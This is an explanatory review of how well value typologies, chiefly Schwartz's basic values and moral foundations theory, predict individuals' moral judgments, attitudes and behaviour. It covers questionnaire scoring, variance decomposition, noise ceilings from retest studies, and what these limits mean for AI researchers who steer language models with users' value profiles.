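# How well value typologies such as Schwartz values and moral foundations predict individual moral and preference judgments

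## What value typologies measure and why AI researchers use them

A value typology describes people by a small, fixed set of values, usually with a score on each. Two typologies dominate the research. Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values began with ten values and now has nineteen, and Jonathan Haidt and colleagues' moral foundations theory has five moral concerns. Psychologists use the scores to compare individuals and cultures. More recently, AI researchers have begun giving the scores to language models in the hope of getting answers that suit the person asking. For both groups, much depends on how well a person's scores on a few values predict that person's judgments about particular cases.

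A hospital clerk learns that a close friend on the staff has been taking home expired medicine for a parent who cannot afford any. Suppose a researcher has to predict whether Maria would say the clerk should report it, and knows only from her value scores that she puts great weight on the welfare of people close to her, a little less on following rules, and hardly any on power. Maria would probably say the clerk should keep quiet, but how far to trust that prediction depends first on what the scores measure.

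### Schwartz's circle of basic values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values such as security are therefore broader than attitudes, which concern a specific object such as a law or a neighbour. The relative importance of values matters because they can conflict. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* that most people think it good to help those close to them, but helping others often competes with taking opportunities for oneself, and people differ in which they put first.

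Schwartz derives his list of basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because interactions and groups break down unless people restrain impulses that might hurt others. He concedes that no test could settle whether the list is complete. As his best evidence that it is, he reports that when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought his survey had missed, the analyses found no further basic value.

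Schwartz arranges the values in a circle because acting on one helps or hinders the pursuit of others. Pursuing personal success (achievement), for example, often also helps a person gain social position (power) but gets in the way of helping friends (benevolence). Compatible values are therefore side by side and conflicting ones are far apart. Two axes summarise this arrangement. The first contrasts openness to change with conservation (order, self-restriction and resistance to change). The second contrasts self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others) with self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own interests).

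| Part of the circle | Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | No split |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | No split |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | No split |
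| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | No split |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
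| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Two more values, face and humility, bring the longer list to nineteen. Face, the wish to maintain one's public image and avoid humiliation, sits between power and security. Humility sits between conservation and self-transcendence.

Schwartz has always seen his ten values as parts of a circular continuum, which he compares to the continuum of colours because anyone may divide it as finely as is useful. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided it into nineteen values. They looked for separable parts within each value's definition, then checked them against maps of how survey items cluster in 344 samples from 83 countries. They kept stimulation whole because the items for excitement, novelty and challenge, which its definition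 names, clustered together. They also found that the old tradition items included humility, which the definition of tradition had never mentioned. Responses to a new questionnaire from 6,059 people in ten countries then supported distinguishing the nineteen values.

The circular arrangement also implies that if an opinion has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism, its correlations with the other values should decrease step by step along both arcs between those two. Researchers who use the theory therefore interpret a person's scores together, considering both the values an act would serve and those it would harm.

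### From answers to a questionnaire profile

Researchers usually measure Schwartz values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read one- or two-line portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One portrait for conformity reads, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Respondents need only recognise their own priorities in a description of someone else, whereas in Schwartz's earlier survey they have to rate abstract words such as "equality".

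The revised version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and a value's raw score is the average of its three ratings. Nine out of ten respondents finish in four to eight minutes, according to *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). The 21-item version in the European Social Survey takes two to five minutes, but its scores are less consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the items behind a score agree more closely, averages 0.57 across the ten values in the short version and 0.77 in the revised one. The short version's alpha is lower partly because Schwartz chose varied items for the older questionnaires to cover each broad value fully, and varied items agree less.

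Raw scores have a further problem, which is that some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Researchers often correct for this by centring, that is, by subtracting the respondent's own average over all items:

$$c_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_v$ is the person's average rating on the items for value $v$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average on the whole questionnaire. Say Anna averages 5.0 on security and 5.2 overall, while Ben averages 4.0 on security and 3.4 overall. Anna has the higher raw score. After centring she stands at −0.2 and Ben at +0.6, so security ranks above Ben's other concerns and slightly below Anna's. Schwartz usually prefers such relative priorities, on the ground that conduct depends on trade-offs between values.

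Because each value has three items, a person's nineteen centred scores must add up to zero. Centring therefore makes someone who cares strongly about everything indistinguishable from someone who is lukewarm about everything but has the same pattern of differences between values. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), accordingly specifies centring for some kinds of analysis and not for others.

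None of the portraits mentions a situation, so Maria's ordinary profile would contain nothing about hospitals. The portraits are general because Schwartz defines values as goals that apply in every situation. But he allows that a person's priorities in a particular setting, such as work, may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can measure those priorities by rewording the instructions.

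### Moral foundations and their questionnaire

Schwartz's values cover what people want out of life, including pleasure and money, while moral foundations theory covers only right and wrong. Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 in opposition to a long tradition that reduced morality to justice, whose best-known figure was Lawrence Kohlberg. In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues compare the foundations to taste receptors. The tongue has five kinds, and very different cuisines all have to please it. They argue that evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, which each culture then edits.

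Each foundation addresses an old problem of social life. Care grew out of protecting vulnerable children, and fairness out of the need to cooperate without being cheated. Loyalty helps coalitions hold together, and authority helps people get along within hierarchies. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, began as an aversion to sources of disease and now extends to ideals such as chastity and piety. Graham and colleagues argue that people mostly judge by quick intuition and reason afterwards, largely to justify their judgments. They present the theory as a description of how people moralise, without claiming who is right, and they expected the list of foundations to change.

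Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they concern the cohesion of groups and institutions. Scores correlate more strongly within these two groups than between them. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports correlations for 1,282 Norwegian respondents: 0.61 between care and fairness, 0.64 to 0.67 among the binding foundations, and 0.08 to 0.37 across the two groups. The five scores therefore provide much less information about a person than five independent measures would.

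The standard instrument is Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), which has 30 scored items in two halves. In the relevance half, respondents rate how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One for loyalty is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty". In the agreement half they respond to statements, such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself", which also counts towards loyalty. Each half has three items per foundation on a scale from 0 to 5, so that a foundation's total runs from 0 to 30. Two unscored items catch people who are not paying attention; one of them is whether someone was good at math. The form gives averages for politically moderate Americans of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity. (A later version, from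 Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, splits fairness into equality and proportionality.)

The two halves of the questionnaire do not measure quite the same thing. With data from 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, found that a statistical model of the questionnaire fits much better once it allows for the two kinds of item, so an answer partly reflects the format of the question. People's reports of what they consider relevant are also a somewhat awkward way to measure fast intuitions. The developers intended the agreement half to get closer to actual judgments, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* includes the objection that its items are less specific to a context than they intended. One item, that people should be loyal even to family members who have done something wrong, is fairly close to the case of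 the hospital clerk, but that case involves a friend rather than family, and medicine that the hospital would have thrown away.

### Scores, types and written descriptions

Most research using value typologies scores each person on five, ten or nineteen continuous dimensions, although the word "typology" suggests sorting people into kinds. Some researchers do sort them. In a laboratory study of cooperation, Schwartz split his participants at the median on benevolence and on power to form four groups, such as those high on benevolence and low on power. *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* uses a statistical method for finding clusters of respondents with similar patterns of scores.

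Sorting people into types by their scores loses information. For example, a median split separates people with nearly identical scores on either side of the median and groups together people at opposite ends of the same half. Types are derived from the scores, so they add no information. They can still be useful when a combination of scores matters, because a simple weighted sum would miss an effect such as low power mattering only in people who also score high on benevolence. A formula that includes interactions between scores could capture this without types.

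For work with language models, the more important distinction is between a questionnaire profile, which is a person's set of scores, and a written value profile, which is a short text about what the person values. A language model usually infers the written profile from the person's earlier ratings. Maria's might read, "Protects friends even when it means bending a rule, unless a third party could get hurt." Neither questionnaire has a scale that can record the exception about harm to a third party.

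The two can look alike because scores are easy to turn into words. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) does this in one experimental condition. It converts a respondent's nineteen centred scores into labels ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority", adds definitions, and puts the resulting text in the model's prompt. This text is still a questionnaire profile, and it contains slightly less information about the respondent than the numbers did because each label covers a range of scores.

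### Why AI researchers want a short description

AI researchers want descriptions of people's values for pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's preferences between answers to shape a model's behaviour. That method in effect fits the model to an average preference, and so treats disagreement among people as noise. Sorensen and colleagues think the disagreement is worth modelling. They also argue that general-purpose systems need to work for many kinds of user, and that many societies regard accepting competing values as a value in itself.

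They distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. It can present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, give answers in the same proportions as some population would, or be steerable. Value typologies are relevant to the third way, steerable pluralism. Given a query $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, a steerable model produces an answer that faithfully reflects $a$. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of steerable pluralism, with one user's values as the attribute.

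Developers often represent the user with a persona, a description of a person by demographics, traits or values that they give to a language model so that it answers as that person would. Andersen and Dichas, for example, put a short Norwegian text before each questionnaire item. In some runs the text described an adult member of a Norwegian survey panel, and in others it described someone who holds the individualizing or the binding concerns. Demographic personas need very little information, but they rely on the assumption that members of a group think alike. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite the risk of stereotyping as a reason to describe the individual's values instead.

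A short value description is practical because it is quick to collect and easy to read. The questionnaires in *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* have ten and twenty items, and even the 57-item version takes a few minutes. Developers can trace an odd answer from the system to a line in the profile, which is hard to do when the system represents a user by a learned string of numbers. Users who disagree with a line such as "ranks security above novelty" can change it.

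Poole and Jahanbakhsh also give a theoretical reason for using values. A record of past requests shows how somebody behaved in those situations, whereas values should carry over to new ones if they are as stable and general as Schwartz holds. That is a strong assumption to rest on a few scores. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can oversimplify the people they are supposed to represent, and Graham and colleagues observe that more elegant theories of morality often describe it less completely. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want a model's answer to express the user's priorities and do not set out to predict what the user would choose. Maria could find her priorities faithfully reflected in advice about the clerk and still think the advice wrong.

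## How much of the variation in judgments a typology could explain

A questionnaire profile describes a person, so it can help predict only the parts of a judgment that depend on who is judging. Judgments also vary because some cases are worse than others and because people don't always give the same answer twice. The most a typology could explain therefore depends on how large each of these sources of variation is.

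### The parts of a judgment

Suppose that many people rate the same set of cases, and that each person rates every case more than once. A common statistical model treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + c_j + h_i + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

Here $y_{ijt}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives case $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the grand mean of all ratings. The term $c_j$ is how much worse than average people consider the case, and $h_i$ is how much harsher than average the person is across all cases. The person-by-case interaction, $p_{ij}$, is how far the person's usual rating of the case departs from $\mu + c_j + h_i$. Response instability, $e_{ijt}$, is how far the rating on that occasion departs from the person's usual rating of the case.

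Suppose people rate how wrong the act in each of several cases is, from 0 to 10, and the average over all people and cases is 5. Most people consider the hospital clerk's keeping quiet fairly mild (−1). Maria is generally slightly stricter than most people (+0.5), but she is lenient when reporting someone would mean betraying a friend (−2). Today she happens to answer a little more strictly than usual (+0.3), so her rating is 2.8.

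If the parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings:

$$\sigma^2_y = \sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_h + \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e$$

Maria's value scores are the same whichever case she is judging. They cannot account for $c_j$, which is the same for everybody, or for day-to-day changes in her answers. If a researcher uses the scores in the same way for every case, they can account only for harshness. People who score high on conformity might, for example, rate most things as more wrong. (Some apparent harshness may also be a habit of choosing high numbers. Uncentred value scores reflect the same habit, so they could predict harshness for a reason that has little to do with values.)

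To account for the interaction, the researcher has to let the weight of each score differ from case to case:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k b_{jk}v_{ik} + u_{ij}$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the person's score on value $k$, $b_{jk}$ is how much that value matters to judgments of case $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is whatever the typology misses. Benevolence might matter a great deal for the clerk and hardly at all for a case of tax fraud. With enough ratings of a case, researchers can estimate its weights. For a new case they have to guess the weights from the description. The interaction matters most to anyone who wants to suit an answer to one person, because two people who are equally strict overall can still disagree about nearly every case.

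### One set of ratings, several values of R²

Variance explained, or R², is the share of variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. Researchers can choose which variation to count, and that choice can make the same scores look like weak or fairly strong predictors.

In an invented example, the total variance of a set of ratings is 100, of which 30 comes from differences between cases, 15 from harshness, 30 from the interaction and 25 from instability. A value profile accounts for 5 of the 15 from harshness and 5 of the 30 from the interaction.

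| Variation to explain | Calculation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, from the profile alone | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| All ratings, from the profile and each case's average rating | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Different people's ratings of one case | 10 / 70 | 14% |
| Stable differences between people on one case | 10 / 45 | 22% |
| Each person's average over 20 cases | 5.25 / 17.75 | 30% |

The 40% is mostly due to knowing which cases people consider bad, and a predictor with no information about the person would already reach 30%. The last row is high for another reason. Averaging over 20 cases divides the variance of both the interaction and instability by 20, so nearly all that remains is harshness. A psychologist who studies strictness in general may well want that average, but it would help little in predicting what Maria thinks about the clerk. For that, the relevant figures are the 14% and 22%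 for people judging the same case. (AI researchers sometimes use usable information instead of R², meaning how far a description of a person lowers a given model's prediction loss on that person's unseen answers.)

Separating the interaction from instability requires asking each person about the same case more than once. If each person rates a case only once, a firm but unusual opinion looks the same as a careless answer. Few researchers collect repeated answers, so few decompositions are available, and the most complete one concerns politics.

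### Ideology and idiosyncratic opinion

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) reanalysed a survey in which 1,137 Americans answered 13 questions about policies such as taxes, abortion and gun control in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again in late February. Each answer option described a specific policy, which reduces the risk that people with the same opinion choose different options.

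The model supposes that behind each chosen option is a position on a continuous scale:

$$y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's place on a single ideological dimension, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly opinions on issue $j$ depend on it. Lauderdale and colleagues define ideology narrowly, as whatever one could predict about an opinion from the person's other opinions, given how opinions usually go together in the population. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is idiosyncratic preference, which is stable but which those other opinions do not predict, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is instability. Since they scale $\theta$ to have a variance of 1, ideology's share of the variation on an issue is

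$$\frac{\beta_j^2}{\beta_j^2 + \omega_j^2 + \sigma_j^2}$$

where $\omega_j^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the idiosyncratic and unstable parts. All of this is variation between people answering the same question, so differences between issues in average opinion do not enter into it.

Averaged over the issues, a single ideological dimension accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncratic preference for 42% and instability for 45%. Ideology therefore accounted for a quarter of the stable variation (14 of the 56 points). Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share to 24% of the total, or about 44% of the stable variation, and left instability unchanged.

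A single value score, such as one for conformity, would be unlikely to explain more than the 14% on average over the same issues. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated their dimension from the opinions they wanted to explain, whereas a value score comes from a separate questionnaire that mentions none of these policies. A whole profile might do better, since it has between five and nineteen scores and the second dimension helped so much. Some of the 42% could depend on values that do not line up with left and right. But the more scores a researcher uses, the more easily they fit chance patterns, so the fair test is held-out prediction, on people or answers not used to fit the model.

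Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable in the survey, yet a person's place on the single ideological dimension barely helped predict them. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care depended most on ideology. Opinions on unions were the least stable.

People also differ in how well a single dimension describes them. Among respondents who knew more about politics, ideology accounted for 23% of the variation and instability for 38%. Among those who knew less, the figures were 12% and 51%. The dimension itself also differed between the groups. Attitudes to guns and unions were the best guide to other opinions in the less informed group and among the worst in the better informed one, which is a problem for any method that applies one set of weights to everybody. State legislators were far more predictable than either group. On questions that both legislators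 and citizens answered, one dimension accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among citizens, so the method alone does not explain the low figure for the public.

These shares would change with other questions, and Lauderdale and colleagues expect less prominent issues to produce more instability. Merging the answer options into three (move policy one way, keep it, move it the other way) raised ideology's share to 20%, with the whole increase coming from instability's share. People were more consistent about the direction they favoured than about how far to go. The study had only two surveys, six weeks apart, so it could not distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

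The same three political scientists argue in a later book, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), that the idiosyncratic part is more than a quirk of the questionnaire. Using surveys that followed the same people in Britain over time, they find that many citizens hold meaningful opinions on particular policies in combinations that ideology does not explain, and that these opinions significantly affect their political choices. In their account, some voters are ideological and others have no real opinions, but neither description fits the public as a whole.

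### Disagreement about moral cases

Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, studied the moral circle, the set of beings that a person considers worthy of moral concern. In two studies with 836 people from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, they estimated how much of the variation in judgments of moral concern came from the targets (humans, animals and other entities), the judges, and the interaction between the two. All three explained a good deal of the variation, and the interaction explained as much as either the targets or the judges did.

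If the variation that depends on the judge were split equally between general generosity of concern and differences in which targets people favor, a profile used in the same way for every target could explain at most half of it. Even a perfect measure of general generosity would miss cases where one person cares more about pigs than about rivers and another, equally generous overall, cares more about rivers.

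The interaction was larger still in *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022). Participants read about six uses of large-scale data collection, such as a small plane that photographs a city around the clock to help the police solve crimes. After stating whether they supported a technology, they rated how closely their position was connected to their core moral convictions and to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. The decomposition covers only these last two ratings, so it describes how moral the issue felt to people, and two people who gave the same ratings could be on opposite sides.

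The interaction between person and technology accounted for 49% of the variation, averaged over three samples of 376, 621 and 589 people. Differences between people in how moral they found the six technologies overall accounted for 29%. Differences between the technologies accounted for only 6%, so people agreed little about which ones raised moral questions. The 6% figure is imprecise because there were only six technologies. In the American sample of 621, the estimate was 10%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 20%.

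The 49% probably overstates how much stable disagreement there was. Kodapanakkal and colleagues separated the interaction from noise by comparing answers to two similar questions asked one after the other. A passing reaction to the plane would raise both answers and so count as interaction. If they had repeated the survey some weeks later, as was done for American policy, that reaction would have shown up as instability.

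They also tried to predict the variation. Traits such as sensitivity to injustice, together with people's average reactions to the technologies, accounted for 30% to 33% of the overall differences between people in the two samples where they tested this. To predict the interaction, they used each person's ratings of each technology: the emotions it provoked, its risks and benefits, trust in whoever ran it, and how far the person's position had to do with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity or liberty. Together, these ratings accounted for 18% of the interaction in the American sample and 6% in the international one, or about 9% and 4% of all the variation. The ratings concern the specific technology being judged, whereas people fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire without knowing what the case will be. Since even these ratings left most of the interaction unexplained, general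 scores are unlikely to do much better on the same outcome.

### How often people reverse their own judgments

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which limits how accurately anyone could predict their answers. This limit is called the noise ceiling. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) asked 241 people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one person's death to save others, for instance by diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. People answered on a scale from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (the agent definitely should not).

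Between the first two rounds, 14% of answers crossed the scale's midpoint, and 12% did between the last two. The rate varied by dilemma, with only 6% of participants reversing their verdict on a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for organs, but 20% doing so on the poisonous gas dilemma in the first interval. In earlier data from 127 people, 10% to 20% also reversed their answers to the agreement items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire over intervals of one year and two and a half years, although Rehren had expected the deliberately difficult dilemmas to produce unusually unstable answers.

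Answers to the dilemmas correlated at 0.67 between the first two rounds and 0.74 between the last two. In the model above, a retest correlation of 0.67 means that 67% of the variance in single answers is stable. The correlation is not squared because both answers contain noise. Predicting from each person's usual answer would therefore give an R² of 67%, while predicting from only one earlier answer would give 0.67², or 45%.

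Dilemmas of this kind ask people whether to act or do nothing, whereas AI researchers more often ask them to choose between two options. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up repeatedly, with the order of patients and details changed to make them harder to recognise. In the larger study, which had 82 participants, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency, because when a window asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

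These figures show how much information about the person could improve predictions. On the most evenly divided pair, 53% of choices went to one patient, so always predicting the more popular choice would be right 53% of the time. Predicting each participant's usual choice would be right about 86% of the time, so a value profile could add up to 33 percentage points. On the least divided of the controversial pairs, where the popular choice was right 72% of the time, it could add up to 16. On the uncontroversial pairs it could add almost nothing, since nearly everyone agreed. A test of a value typology will therefore produce high accuracy but reveal little about the typology if it includes many easy cases.

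In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Choices were most stable when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less stable when the two patients were more evenly matched by the participant's own standards, and among people who took more of the facts into account.

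People with unstable judgments were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and decision rules were both unstable than for those who were stable in both. For a language model trained on all participants' choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

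How strictly to treat the ceiling depends on why people change their answers. Rehren reasoned that if people had changed their minds for good reasons, the changes would last. Instead, the odds of reversing a judgment between the second and third rounds were over seven times higher for people who had already reversed it once. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse a judgment. These results suggest that people were wavering. But about half of the participants in the kidney study came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be because they were tired or because they were gradually settling on a view. If they were settling on a view, some of the apparent noise in a retest is predictable in principle, and the true ceiling is a little higher.

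Questionnaire answers also fluctuate, though apparently not enough to make a profile useless. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had 80 students answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in one sitting, using a slider so that they could not easily repeat their earlier answers. Answers varied notably more between people than within one person. The best-fitting model had two sources of fluctuation, one for the individualizing foundations and one for the binding foundations, so the noise in the scores seems to follow that division too.

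### What a correlation means for one person

Psychologists usually report how well a value predicts a judgment as a correlation, $r$. With a single predictor, R² is simply $r^2$, so a correlation of 0.3 means that the score accounts for 9% of the variation. Another way to make a correlation concrete is to split both the score and the judgment at the median and count how many people are on the side that the score predicts. If both are normally distributed, that share is

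$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Correlation | Variance explained | People on the predicted side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |

A correlation of 0.3 would put about 60% of people on the right side of the median, compared with 50% by guessing. It would also reduce the typical prediction error by less than 5%, to $\sqrt{1 - 0.09}$, or about 0.95, of its original size.

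Measurement error lowers the correlation that a researcher can observe. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that is not noise, and if the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

If a value score and a judgment both have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect relationship between them would produce a correlation of only 0.6, or an R² of 36%. Reliabilities near 0.6 are realistic. The short Schwartz questionnaire has an average alpha of 0.57, and Rehren's dilemmas had a first retest correlation of 0.67, which together limit the observed correlation to about 0.62. This limit is approximate because alpha is only a rough substitute for reliability when the items are so varied.

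Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to correct a correlation for measurement error. If both measures have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.3 implies a true correlation of 0.5, and R² rises from 9% to 25%. The corrected figure helps in deciding whether values and judgments are related, but it overstates how well one could predict Maria's next answer, because the researcher has only her noisy scores and her answer will be noisy too.

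Sorting people into types also reduces accuracy. After a median split, everyone in the upper half gets the same prediction, based on the average score in that half. In a normal distribution, that average is 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation falls to 80% of its former value, and R², its square, falls to about 64%. A score that explained 9% of the variation now explains 5.7%. Using more types reduces the loss. Three groups of equal size keep 79% of the original R², and four keep 86%. These figures assume that judgments change steadily with the score. If judgments jumped at the median, the split would lose nothing, but a researcher would need evidence of such a jump before relying on it.

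### Accurate about groups, weak about individuals

A score that predicts individual judgments poorly can still predict group averages very well. Suppose a value correlates at 0.3 with a judgment among 2,000 people, and a researcher splits them at the median of the value. The average judgments of the two halves will differ by about 0.48 standard deviations, with a standard error of only 0.04, so a repeat of the study would find nearly the same difference. But four in ten people would still fall on the opposite side of the median judgment from the one their value score predicts.

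The contrast is sharper if the researcher sorts the same 2,000 people into ten groups of 200 by their scores and compares only the group averages. The expected correlation between value and judgment is then about 0.97, because other influences on people's judgments mostly cancel out when averaged over 200 people. A language model that uses value scores could likewise reproduce the proportions of answers in a population, which is one of the kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish, and still often be wrong about the person it is talking to.

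Those other influences cancel out only if they are much the same in every group. Suppose nurses and lawyers have the same average value scores, but nurses know that the hospital destroys expired medicine, while lawyers assume that it returns the medicine for a refund. The lawyers would probably judge the clerk's silence more harshly. Averaging over more people in each group would make that difference clearer, but their value scores would not predict it.

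## How well Schwartz values predict attitudes and behaviour

Psychologists have correlated Schwartz values with opinions, votes, everyday habits and choices in laboratory games. The correlations are strongest when the outcome closely resembles something on the values questionnaire. For most other outcomes, values explain at most a tenth of the differences between people.

### Attitudes and votes

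Attitudes are the closest outcome to values, since both are evaluations that people report on rating scales. *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer, sorted social attitudes by moral foundation. It found that attitudes about care and fairness followed the axis from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, while attitudes about authority and purity followed the axis from openness to conservation. Attitudes to one's own group fit this pattern less well, because they depended on the country as much as on people's motives.

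Among 18,357 people in 21 countries, religiosity correlated most positively with tradition and most negatively with hedonism, according to Fischer's chapter in Roccas and Sagiv's *Values and Behavior* (2017). This pattern fits Schwartz's circle of values, and an earlier meta-analysis of 8,551 people in 15 countries found much the same.

The strength of these links varied between countries. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, report that Boer and Fischer found stronger links in individualistic countries, where people follow social norms less closely and are freer to act on their values. But Fischer writes that values and religiosity were more closely linked in collectivist populations, and in places that faced fewer threats. Individualism may strengthen some links and weaken others. Researchers who estimate how much each value matters to an opinion in one country therefore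 can't assume that the same weights hold in another.

Votes are less directly related to values than attitudes are. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) compared the values of 20,464 survey respondents with experts' ratings of the parties they had voted for. Values shared 8% of their variance with the party's position on cultural issues, which runs from green and liberal to traditional and nationalist, 4% with its position on economic issues, and 1% with how populist it was. The equivalent correlations are about 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10. A correlation of 0.28 would put about 59% of people on the predicted side of the median.

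Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen argue that attitudes are not a substitute for votes. Voters also respond to party loyalty or a candidate's looks, and many hold conflicting opinions, such as supporting both absolute free speech and a ban on certain books. Researchers could therefore reach quite different conclusions about values and voting depending on which opinions their survey included. The links between values and voting were generally stronger among more educated people and in western Europe. They were also stronger for cultural issues that the party emphasised. Some of this may be due to the party's influence on its voters. For example, someone who picks a party because its leader has a pleasant voice may come to care about nature after hearing the party campaign on it.

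### Everyday behaviour

Researchers usually study behaviour by picking acts that they expect to express a particular value and asking people how often they perform them. Bardi and Schwartz (2003) did this in three studies, reported in *Values and Behavior*. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Maria's judgment of the clerk most obviously involves benevolence and conformity, so these results suggest that her values would predict it poorly.

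Even the strong relationships partly reflect how researchers choose the acts. In later versions of the method, the acts include doing risky things for the thrill of it, for stimulation, and celebrating ethnic or religious holidays, for tradition. Someone who has just said they value excitement or tradition has almost answered these questions already. The same person also reports both their values and their behaviour, so a habit of giving high ratings, or a wish to appear consistent, can raise the correlation.

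In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked 703 people in Poland how often they had performed each of 209 everyday acts in the past year. The acts came from an existing inventory, so they weren't chosen to fit the values. The same people filled in the 57-item values questionnaire about two weeks later, which made it harder for them to match one set of answers to the other. Most of the correlations between values and acts were weak. The table gives some of them, adjusted for age and gender.

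| Act | Value | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to a religious programme | Tradition | 0.37 | 14% |
| Bought a book | Self-direction (thought) | 0.32 | 10% |
| Became intoxicated | Hedonism | 0.26 | 7% |
| Changed a habit to help the environment | Universalism (nature) | 0.25 | 6% |
| Tried something completely new | Stimulation | 0.17 | 3% |
| Donated money to charity | Universalism (concern) | 0.05 | 0.3% |
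| Donated money to charity | Benevolence (caring) | −0.01 | 0% |

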